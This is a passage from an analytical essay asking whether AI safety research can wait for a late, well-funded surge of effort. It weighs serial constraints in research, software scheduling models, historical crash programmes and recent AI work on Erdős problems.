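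A solution may also take several breakthroughs in a fixed order. Suppose there are five, and each team has a 2% chance per year of finding the next one, which it then shares with the others. One team would need 250 years on average. Fifty teams would need about eight years, but their total effort would rise from 250 team-years to roughly 390. Five hundred teams would need almost exactly five years, or 2,500 team-years. Adding more teams can't bring the time below five years, because each of the five steps takes at least one year-long attempt. A reply to Hanson compared AI safety with the invention of public-key encryption. Whether that comparison supports a late push depends on whether safety needs one such idea or five that build on each other.

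### Growth and the race between two fields

The dispute about serial work in AI safety is older than Hanson's comment. In 2013 Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth might be good news. He thought the outcome depended on a race between safe and unsafe AI, and that if safe AI lost, the most likely reason would be that its theory required a long series of steps, each depending on the last. Safety work seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight, whereas the builders of an unsafe system could combine many separately made pieces and would gain more from raw computing power. Growth would give both fields more people and money, but the builders of unsafe AI could use them better.

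He said he would prefer a world in which unsafe AI arrived by default in 2055 to one in which it arrived in 2035. Counting from 2013, the first world has 42 years for safety research and the second has 22. A chain of research that takes thirty years fits only into the longer period, however rich the world has become by 2035. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should take or avoid chances to speed up economic growth. He did not propose slowing the economy deliberately, since he expected any such attempt to have very little effect.

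One critic listed the separate claims that this argument needs and put the probability that all of them were true below 1%. Yudkowsky objected that people can make almost any event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. Another critic accepted that serial limits matter but thought they held back AI developers more than safety researchers, because semiconductor research already had all the money it could use and safety research did not. Amdahl's formula supports this reply. Even if the same share of work in both fields must be done in sequence, extra people speed up a tiny field almost in proportion to their number and hardly affect a huge one. The argument from growth therefore needs safety research to be both more serial than AI development and large enough for its serial steps to be the main limit. The second condition was doubtful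 in 2013, when very few people worked on the subject.

Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth would have the opposite effect. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, better tools and fewer chores let each researcher get more done in a lifetime, which is more like having time slow down. One person can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided among themselves, and less is lost when a career ends and a newcomer has to start again.

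Their disagreement comes down to two speeds. Let growth make AI arrive k times sooner and let it make each researcher j times faster at serial work. A chain of D years then has to fit into a deadline of T years:

D/j ≤ T/k.

In Yudkowsky's argument, j is close to 1, and in Grace's it is large. In Yudkowsky's example, k is about 1.9, so growth would help safety only if researchers got through dependent steps nearly twice as fast. Grace mentioned driverless cars, but saving an hour of driving a day adds about an eighth to an eight-hour working day, far short of doubling it. Better tools for the research itself could do much more. A program that checks a proof in seconds shortens every step that would otherwise wait for a colleague to check it. How far j rises depends on whether researchers spend most of their time on tasks like checking proofs or on thinking, which no tool had sped up much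 when Grace wrote.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, doubted that the overall speed of AI work mattered much. In a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2019) published as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, Robert Wiblin asked him about all AI work, including safety, going 20% faster. Christiano answered that everything would mostly just happen earlier and that the long-term effect was close to neutral. He thought other effects, such as the amount of computing hardware available, were small and very hard to reason about. He considered it far more important to change which problems people solved first.

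Wiblin's question assumed that safety would speed up in proportion, which Yudkowsky had denied, so Christiano's answer does not settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky. In a more relevant passage of the interview, Christiano imagined twice as many people working on AI, half of whom cared about the long-term outcome. He thought this a good trade, even though it would leave less time to think about alignment, because a field with so many concerned people would handle problems better when they arose. He did not claim that they would finish the research sooner. Adding such people can therefore be worth some lost time even if they cannot shorten the longest chain of steps.

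### A thousand person-years in two parts

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, gave a numerical example of the serial argument. He supposed that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into separate pieces of five years each. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and nobody can finish a chain in less time.

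One person would need 1,000 years for all this, and ten people would need 100. Forty people could do it in 25 years, with four working on the chains and the other 36 completing five pieces each. Adding more people would not shorten the project further, because each chain takes 25 years. Although a tenth of the work is in the chains, the greatest possible speed-up is fortyfold rather than tenfold, because the four chains can run at the same time. If the same 100 person-years formed a single chain, the project would take at least 100 years. If they formed twenty chains of five years each, enough people could finish it in five years.

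Soares used the model to argue against researchers who advanced AI and justified this by the alignment work they did along the way. If AGI is 26 years off, he wrote, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 of the divisible years. The researchers would have finished nine tenths of the work, but they could not replace the two years lost for steps that must be done in order.

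With the same numbers and AGI 26 years away, the chains have to start within a year, but the divisible part can wait until year 21, provided that 180 people are available then. Hanson's advice to wait is therefore right for nine tenths of the work. The chains make up the remaining tenth and need only four people, hardly more than the few he wanted to have working on the problem already.

Four people are too few, however, if researchers often go wrong. In Soares's more realistic version of the divisible part, 1,800 people work for ten years, and a tenth of them do the job correctly half of the time. Suppose, similarly, that each attempt at a 25-year chain has a one-in-ten chance of success and that the attempts are independent. For a 90% chance of completing all four chains, 35 people must attempt each one, for a total of 140 people and 3,500 person-years. They must all begin at once, because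 nobody will know which attempts have failed until it is too late to start another. With failures on this scale, the early start would take 35 times as many person-years as the 100 in the simple model.

The model depends on the 25-year figure, which Soares based on historical impressions, not measurement. He doubted that anything like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, happens unless someone withdraws for several years to rework the basic concepts. He also thought that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and that a new generation learns the techniques that come with those ideas while still young enough to replace the ideas themselves. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argued, five years of intense work at the end will not be enough, however famous the problem has become. The time needed to train a generation is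 nearly fixed, and he considered even 25 years fast for this kind of progress.

Soares imagined an opponent making essentially Hanson's argument, that money and the best minds will supply many more researcher-years once dangerous AI is near. He replied that this assumes there is little serial work to do.

He accepted that some alignment research can be done in parallel. Many people could study an AI system's behaviour at the same time, and he thought the closer work is to such observation, the easier it is to divide among researchers. Work that first needs the right concepts is hard to divide. Research into the internal workings of AI systems involves both kinds of work. One commenter pointed out that finding a good way to interpret a new type of system may be a serial step, after which many people can apply the method.

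Another commenter objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which may be the most serial human activities, and that engineering is much easier to divide among people. Soares's side replied that alignment is not yet engineering, but that a huge number of engineers could help once somebody has worked out how to do it in principle. Both sides therefore agree that a late push works for the engineering, and they differ over how much theory has to come first. People who think only a full theory will do have every reason to start on it now, while those who expect testing and repair to be good enough for the systems in question have little reason to worry about a long series of steps.

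The commenter who raised engineering also noted that prioritizing serial work requires knowing which work is serial, and that this knowledge may come from parallel research. Someone else asked whether developing AGI also requires long chains of serial steps. If it does, work on the divisible parts of AI development does not bring the deadline closer, and Soares's complaint applies only to researchers who advance the longest chain. He would probably answer that developers who can progress by enlarging existing systems have few such chains left.

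In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time. Able newcomers tend to start their own directions rather than speed up existing ones. If four such directions are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of success, there is a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. More researchers improve the odds in that case, as long as they start early enough to complete their work.

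### A limit that better methods can raise

Soares's chains have a fixed length, but Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, proposes a limit that can change with better tools. In his example, engineers want to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and a larger team would then be useful.

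Trammell calls such aids parallelization technology. Another example is the software with which the AI company Anthropic coordinates teams of AI agents on a single project. The useful research input at any moment is whichever is smaller, the people and machines available or the number that current methods can put to work together. If P stands for that number, a simple version of his idea changes the growth equation to

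(dA/dt)/A = θ · min(N, P)^λ · A^(−β).

If P is 200 when the warning comes, a sponsor who hires 1,000 researchers gets no more progress than one who hires 200, whatever the value of λ. Trammell thinks that in the past P has usually grown fast enough that the supply of researchers, rather than P, limited progress. If he is right, most published estimates of λ come from periods when P was not the limit, so they cannot be used to estimate P.

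He is mainly concerned with what happens when AI systems take over AI research. Better algorithms then allow the same computers to run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In the usual models, this cycle leads to an explosion if algorithms have historically improved faster than the research input behind them. If parallel work is limited, the result also depends on how quickly P rises. The last column of the table shows an example where λ and β are both 1 and each doubling of A quadruples the number of AI researchers.

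| Growth of P | Result in Trammell's model | Change in the growth rate each time A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | The usual explosion | Doubles |
| Faster than technology, slower than research input | A slower explosion | Rises by 41%, if P grows as A^1.5 |
| Just fast enough for steady exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, without continuing acceleration | None |

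Trammell and Korinek had already made a similar distinction. In their account, automated research speeds up growth if the work is highly parallel, but may leave growth bounded if it is not.

AI research also has steps that must follow one another. Trammell shows that a company could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had. A model with ten trillion parameters has at least 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, and just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to use the results of earlier experiments to choose later ones. Each experiment also has its own serial depth, because parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or other technical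 advances shorten a single run.

The researchers must also coordinate, which AI systems have an advantage in doing. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can exchange code and records. Trammell expects this to raise P a great deal, but only once. He also names gains that do not depend on the number of researchers, such as each AI researcher having better judgement about what to try. In Soares's model, better judgement could shorten a chain of steps that extra copies would not.

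Hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast P grows. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Experimenters could see at what population size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

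He wants the design to separate the effect of working in parallel (λ) from the growing difficulty of the problem (β). Running every population for a fixed period makes this harder, because a larger population gets further and faces harder improvements. Recording how long each population takes to reach the same score would avoid this. If ten agents take sixteen hours and a hundred take four, λ is about 0.6 over that range. If a thousand agents also take four hours, parallel work has reached a limit.

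The full paper suggests a second test using the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If two changes each cut training time by 10% on their own and by 19% together, they are separable, and two teams could have found them at the same time. If one of them does nothing without the other, people probably had to find them in order. *GitSwarm* (2026), which describes AI agents that build on each other's work in a shared store of code and results, includes several research tasks lasting many hours. It notes that steady improvement on such a task does not show how much the agents relied on earlier discoveries. Finding that out requires a close analysis of what each agent did and which experiments it used.

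When researchers train a small language model, they also get a score for every experiment within hours. The theoretical work that Soares thought most serial has no such score, so we would learn more from these tests about the experimental part of safety research, which he already expected to split well into parallel work.

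## What happened when effort was concentrated into less time

Until someone runs such tests, the best evidence about a late push comes from projects whose sponsors paid to finish sooner. The evidence is uneven because nobody did the same project both in a hurry and at a normal pace. Researchers have instead compared different projects or asked managers what another schedule would have cost. It also helps to look at how much scientists already knew when the famous crash programmes were funded.

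### Software written in a hurry

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, one of the largest software projects of the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he concluded from it that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project before they are useful, and teaching them takes time from the people already writing the program. A larger team also spends more time on communication, since n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five programmers and 1,225 for fifty.

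Suppose six programmers have 18 person-months of work left and a deadline in two months. They would need three months, so their manager hires three more people. If each newcomer needs a month of full-time teaching from an experienced colleague, only three people do useful work in the first month, and the project takes about 2.7 months. That misses the deadline but is faster than without the new hires. If the teaching takes two months, the project takes 3.3 months, which is slower than without them. Brooks's law therefore holds when training is long compared with the work that remains. According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification".

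The same arithmetic applies to a research field that recruits after a warning. If a thousand newcomers join a hundred researchers, the researchers have to stop most of their own work to teach them, unless the newcomers can teach themselves.

A critic writing in Communications of the ACM argues that Brooks's law describes only bad management, though he agrees that thirty programmers cannot do in a day what one does in a month. QSM, a firm that sells software estimates, examined its own database of finished projects in *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*. Small projects with aggressive staffing finished in the average time or less, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. Large projects with big teams took about as long as others, cost more and had worse quality. These figures do not refute Brooks, because they describe large teams in general rather than people added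 to a late project. They give more reason to doubt a late push than his law does, since the extra staff on large projects saved hardly any time. QSM's researchers also conceded, in Project Times' *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later*, that maxims like Brooks's hold for many projects and perhaps most.

Brooks ended his essay with a broader claim, drawn from experience and quoted in *the miserable mathematics of the man month* (Jones, 2010): "The number of months of a project depends on its sequential constraints." He added that the largest useful team depends on the number of independent subtasks. A manager can plan for fewer people and more months, but cannot get a workable schedule with more people and fewer months, because serial depth limits how much the project can be shortened.

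#### Putnam's equation

Lawrence Putnam, who founded QSM, tried to put a number on the price of haste. Let S be the size of a program in lines of code, K the total effort and t the development time. Putnam defined the difficulty of a project as K/t² and took productivity to fall in proportion to difficulty raised to the power 2/3. Since size is productivity times effort,

S = C · (K/t²)^(−2/3) · K = C · K^(1/3) · t^(4/3),

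where C reflects the tools and methods of the day. For a program of a given size, K is proportional to 1/t⁴. A schedule that is 10% shorter takes 52% more effort, and one that is half as long takes 16 times as much. Putnam and Thayer drew the practical lesson that an organisation can save a great deal by planning to take slightly longer, provided that it decides this before the project starts.

If effort is proportional to 1/tⁿ, the crossing from n to the crowding exponent λ is λ = 1/(n + 1), so Putnam's fourth power corresponds to a λ of 0.2, close to the bottom of the published range for research. An article in Communications of the ACM notes that other estimating models use other values of n. In QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, Putnam recalled that he got his exponents from a nearly homogeneous set of projects and that the data were fuzzy. He also recalled that some rival formulas left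 out the trade-off or gave it a weight of one, which means a λ of 0.5.

In Barry Boehm's COCOMO II, the best-known rival to Putnam's equation, finishing a project in three quarters of its normal time takes about 43% more effort, compared with 216% more under Putnam's equation. Boehm's model does not allow the schedule to be cut by more than a quarter. In *A theorem of software engineering*, Meyer (2019) argues that extra staff can shorten a project by only about a quarter, however many people join, and that this limit deserves to be better known than Brooks's law.

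All these figures come from projects whose managers chose the schedule and staff for their own reasons. Badly run projects take longer and cost more, so the records can understate the cost of working faster. They can also overstate it when managers hire extra people because the work has turned out to be hard. The data support the direction of the effect much better than they support the fourth power.

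### Industrial development

Economists have studied the same trade-off in the development of new products. In the early 1970s Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues collected data on 29 product innovations and estimated how much each would have cost on a faster or slower schedule. They relied on managers' estimates, since each firm had followed only one schedule. Faster development cost more, partly because firms save time by overlapping stages. A firm that builds its production line while engineers are still testing the prototype saves several months, but has to rebuild the line if the tests go badly.

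In a 1989 review of such studies, Samuel Graves estimated that each 1% cut in time usually raised cost by 1 to 2%. The same conversion as before gives a λ between 0.33 and 0.5. If the relation held for much larger cuts, halving the schedule would multiply the cost by two to four. The studies cannot confirm that it does, because few of the firms had considered cutting so much.

The trade-off also appears in projects with little left to discover. Teece (2008), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a chapter reprinting work from the 1970s, estimated it for twenty projects in which companies set up factories abroad using existing American technology. The companies already knew how to make the product, but finishing faster still cost more. At least some of the extra cost therefore comes from ordinary coordination rather than the uncertainty of research.

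*The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation* (Mansfield, 1988) compared about 200 Japanese and American firms. The Japanese firms innovated faster and more cheaply in some industries, notably machinery, but not in all. They had this advantage only when they used technology from outside the firm, so their speed depended on how much of the work others had already done.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb is the usual example of money replacing time. General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942, and his team tested a bomb 34 months later, in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed around 125,000 people at its peak in 1944.

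The physics came earlier and cost very little. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. The first American government grant for the work, in 1939, was $6,000. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a small quantity of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Glenn Seaborg's group identified plutonium early in 1941. When Groves arrived, scientists knew of two materials that should explode and several ways to produce them.

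More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made enriched uranium and plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took about 4%. Building factories is much closer to digging a ditch than to discovering fission, so a larger workforce could speed it up. Groves did not know which method of separating uranium would work on a large scale, so he used the money to build plants for several at once, along with reactors to make plutonium. Trying one method after another would have been cheaper but might have taken many more years.

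One part of the work still had to wait for another. The designers at Los Alamos planned a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In the spring of 1944, when the first samples from a reactor reached the laboratory, Emilio Segrè's group found that this plutonium would start to react too early for the gun to work. Nobody could have measured this before a reactor produced the samples. The laboratory gave up the design in July and moved most of its people to implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. A small group had worked on implosion since 1943, and without its head start the change would have taken longer.

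The project therefore shows that people can build and test quickly in a surge once the main ideas exist, but it is little evidence that a surge can produce those ideas. Groves would have had nothing to build if he had received the same $2 billion in 1935.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first mRNA vaccine that December. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, usually cited as the previous record, took about four years. In 2020, the United States government alone committed more than $10 billion to developing, making and buying COVID-19 vaccines.

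Vaccine companies normally finish one phase of testing, study the results and raise money before they begin the next. In 2020 they started later phases while earlier ones were still running. They also built factories and made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments had agreed to cover much of the loss if they didn't. This cut the time spent waiting, but the companies still ran the tests.

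Money could shorten some of the delays in the large final trials, but not all of them. A trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease for statisticians to compare the vaccinated group with the others. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people and based their main result on 170 cases. At the same rate of infection, half as many volunteers would have needed about twice as long to produce those cases. But enrolling more people could not shorten the three weeks between the two doses, or the wait for the roughly two months of safety data that the American regulator required after the second.

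Here too, much of the research was old. Scientists had injected mRNA into mice as early as 1990. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify mRNA so that the body would not attack it. Outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, had drawn attention to the spike protein as a target, and by 2017 researchers knew how to hold a coronavirus spike in the shape that produces the best antibodies. Moderna could design its vaccine within days because of this work. The German company CureVac also ran a fast, well-funded programme, but it used unmodified mRNA, and its first vaccine was only about 48% effective. Many researchers blamed the missing modification, although a lower dose and new variants may also have contributed.

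Heavy funding has not given researchers the knowledge they need to make an HIV vaccine. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. Funders have since spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year for decades, but no regulator has approved one. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells, and almost nobody clears an infection naturally, so vaccine designers have no successful immune response to copy. Most people recover from COVID-19, so designers of its vaccines did have one. Budgets alone, in 1984 and 2020, would not have been enough to predict which programme would succeed.

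The bomb and the vaccines are also famous partly because they worked. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew. Some supporters of the American "war on cancer", which began in 1971, hoped for a cure by the bicentennial in 1976. People rarely cite these programmes when they argue that enough money can solve a problem in time. Nobody has a complete list of crash programmes, so we can't calculate how often they succeed, but the rate is surely lower than the famous examples suggest.

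### Sudden increases in funding

The sponsor of a crash programme wants one product, whereas a late push on a broad problem would look more like a sudden rise in a whole field's budget. The United States tried this with medical research. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of such research, from about $13.6 billion to $27 billion. Universities hired researchers and built laboratories, which then needed grants of their own. Applications kept rising after the budget growth stopped, and the success rate for research project applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

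Funding grew for only five years, so someone who began a doctorate when it started to rise would still have been years away from running a laboratory when it levelled off. The doubling shows that a surge brings in people who still need support after it ends. That matters less for a problem with a real deadline, after which the work may no longer be necessary, than for one where the alarm turns out to be false. The doubling can't be used to estimate λ, because medicine has no agreed measure of progress and nobody knows what the same researchers would have found with less money.

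Part of any sudden increase in research spending also goes to higher pay, because most of the money is spent on salaries and the number of trained people grows slowly. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee used American wage surveys to show that the salaries of scientists and engineers rose significantly when the government spent more on research, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending buys could be 30 to 50% too high. Private firms had to pay the higher salaries too, which reduced the research they could afford.

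A sponsor who does not want to wait for new scientists can try to attract scientists who work on other topics. Kyle Myers estimated what this costs in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The NIH sometimes reserves money for a particular topic, and Myers compared the topics of these offers with the earlier work of the scientists who applied. Scientists needed substantial expected funding to move even slightly away from their existing subject. He also found that those who pursued the targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost.

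Myers studied ordinary times, and scientists might change topics for less money in a frightening emergency. Thousands turned to COVID-19 in 2020 without waiting for a special grant, but many of them were virologists, immunologists and epidemiologists who already worked close to the subject. An emergency in a small or unfamiliar field would have fewer researchers in related fields to draw on. Hanson's fourth premise, that people can move large resources to the problem when the signs appear, may therefore depend as much on the size of the related fields as on the size of the fund.

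### Erdős problems and AI

A recent surge of effort in mathematics faced no such shortage of labour. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. From late 2025, hobbyists and AI companies used language models to try to solve hundreds of them, some of which had been open for at least 50 years.

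The age of a problem is a poor guide to how much effort people have put into it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, made this point on a public page that tracks AI contributions. The Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty, and many of the easier ones had never been seriously studied.

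In an early campaign in December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave an AI agent from Google DeepMind all 700 problems that the site then marked as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent's own checking left 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 badly flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended. Of the remaining 13, eight already had solutions in the published literature and five seemed to be new.

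Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems were open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". Their experts thought that none of the five new solutions was worth a research paper and that the right specialist could easily have found any of them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include answers that the agent found in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that the solutions of January 2026 were generally considered easy to obtain, and that one of the problems had appeared in a Chinese selection contest for school pupils in 2012.

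These results came from a surge of effort on neglected work, and such a surge can save considerable time. Mathematicians tried another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems, slightly improving the best known solution to 23 and matching it on 36. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of the results, while his team got comparable ones in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields.

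#### Problems that people had tried to solve

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Neglect of the problem can't explain this result. The Indian Express's *AI solved an 80-year maths problem* reports that Bloom had ranked it among his ten favourite Erdős problems and thought a solution was still far off. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the question. Within weeks, mathematicians had improved the result, and other important problems had been solved with related techniques.

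The tools already existed, as nuclear physics did in 1942, but this problem still needed an idea rather than a building programme, and many capable people had looked for it. A problem can therefore stay unsolved through decades of human work because no one has connected two fields, and a system that has read widely in both may find the connection quickly. This is a more hopeful precedent for a late push than the bomb, since no one had to complete a new theory first.

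In August OpenAI announced ten more results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The company said each cost less than $2,000, but as Willison (2026) noted, it did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to correct for this. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought were difficult and important. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A solution counted only if a program could verify the proof, so a model also had to translate its argument into Lean, a formal language for proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four solved none.

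Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets, repeated attempts and different set-ups, and the model solved five of the 68. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for its original run.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
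| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each, counting the failures, and the next three cost roughly $67,000 each. Even these figures make the extra spending look more productive than it was. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the model had already disproved one of the three, Problem 1, for $405 in the original run. That result didn't count because it was over budget, which a pricing error had allowed. Excluding Problem 1, the extra $200,000 produced two solutions.

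Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the oldest of his problems that had remained open. GPT-6 Astra disproved it in 27 hours in the faster of its two successful attempts. But the same model made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that all 172 would fail would be only 3%. At least at these budgets, the model seems to solve some problems fairly readily and many others hardly ever. The attempts were not a controlled test of spending, and some may have contained a correct idea that the model could not put into Lean. Still, they resemble the fifty teams that all try the same approaches, in that more copies of one model help much less than you would expect from their number.

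In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 papers by AI agents that used an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the agents solved at least 372 of the 4,000 problems the company had posed, and that the average solution took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. In the roughly two months to 29 October, people and AI systems together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures that Bloom had chosen for their difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release.

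OpenAI has not disclosed which of the 4,000 problems its agents failed to solve, and only 127 of the solutions came with a formal proof that a computer can check. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that the company later corrected or withdrew some papers. Both the model and the spending differed from Epoch AI's, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed to the gain. The low average cost per solution suggests the model mattered more.

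The surge shortened the search for proofs much more than it shortened the rest of mathematical work. For Feng and colleagues, the longest and hardest step was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the right question. Many of OpenAI's October papers run to more than 100 pages, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out what is new in them. Machines did one part of the work in hours, but the part that people do still takes nearly as long as before, as Amdahl's formula would predict.

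### Which problems yielded to a surge

A fair comparison would need a list of surges drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. Tao made the same complaint about AI and mathematics in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Feng and colleagues avoided this by reporting the outcomes of all 700 of their problems, and Epoch AI did so by fixing the 68 conjectures in advance and publishing every model's score. Anyone who had followed only that summer's announcements would have expected a much higher score than two out of 68.

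Even with this bias, the successes had a clear test of what worked, which most of the failures lacked. Groves knew what his factories had to produce, vaccine makers could count infections, and a computer could check a proof. People could therefore try many things at once, discard the failures quickly and put more money into what worked. But a clear test is not enough. The nuclear aircraft also had a clear goal, but its engineers never managed to build a reactor that was both powerful and light, with enough shielding to protect the crew. HIV researchers can also measure infections, but they have not found a protective immune response that a vaccine could reliably produce.

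Earlier work largely explains why the bomb and the vaccines came so quickly, but it only partly explains the speed of the mathematics. Some of the famous Erdős problems required combining ideas in a way nobody had before, and AI systems did so within days. Whether this would happen in other fields depends on how easy it is to check an answer. A false proof does little harm once a computer has rejected it, but a wrong theory of how to control an advanced AI system might look right until people relied on it. A late push on AI safety would be most likely to succeed on work that resembles a vaccine trial, such as testing many candidate safeguards against known kinds of failure. None of these cases shows people using a surge of effort to work out what the test should be.

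## What is gained by waiting

Hanson expected that by waiting, people would learn what to test and have better tools and more money. A surge of effort may not show them what to test. The value of each gain depends on how long people wait, who does the learning in the meantime, and whether anyone can still use the savings well at the end.

### Better knowledge

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people are nearsighted about time. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. He imagined a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. It may then turn out that AI was not the largest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that regulation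 would have done more good. She could not be blamed for not knowing this, but she would have achieved more by starting later.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He did not derive the figure, but fairly ordinary doubts are enough to produce it. Suppose there are even odds that the researcher picked the right risk, even odds that she picked the right part of it, and even odds that nobody else would have done the work. Her ten years then have a one in eight chance of mattering. If later tools would halve the work needed, her research is worth about 6% of what a well-informed successor could do with the same effort. The successor will have doubts too, and if half of the later work also misses its target, the figure rises to about 12%.

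Ord's guess already includes the benefit of better tools, so anyone who uses it should not count that benefit again. The guess also assumes a gap of 25 to 35 years, because he cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. If the value of research rises tenfold over thirty years at a steady rate, it rises by only about 50% over five. Someone who expects human-level AI soon therefore has much less to gain from waiting for a clearer view of what research is needed.

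Researchers may learn in bursts, however, and Hanson expected them to learn most once the systems themselves existed. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that nobody yet knew how advanced AI would be built, how it would fit into the economy, or on what terms people would buy and use it. He also cited a psychological theory that people thinking about distant things trust simple, abstract accounts too much and neglect messy details. He was explaining why forecasts of AI go wrong, but plans for research on distant AI could go wrong in the same way. By 2026 researchers had plenty of actual systems to study, so they had some of the knowledge that Hanson wanted to wait for. How much more they would gain by waiting depends on how much the dangerous systems will differ from these.

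#### Option value

Option value is the economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974, using the example of an owner deciding whether to build on wild land. Because development cannot be undone, the owner should count the chance of learning what the land is worth in its natural state as a reason to wait.

Suppose water runs down one side of a house or the other, with even odds, and the owner has money for only one drainage ditch. A ditch dug today has a 50% chance of being on the correct side. If a summer shower will show where the water goes, waiting for it raises the chance to 100%, so the option to wait is worth 50 percentage points. If the shower indicates the correct side only 80% of the time, the option is worth 30 points. It is worth nothing if the owner would dig on the left whatever the shower showed,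 or could move a finished ditch for free.

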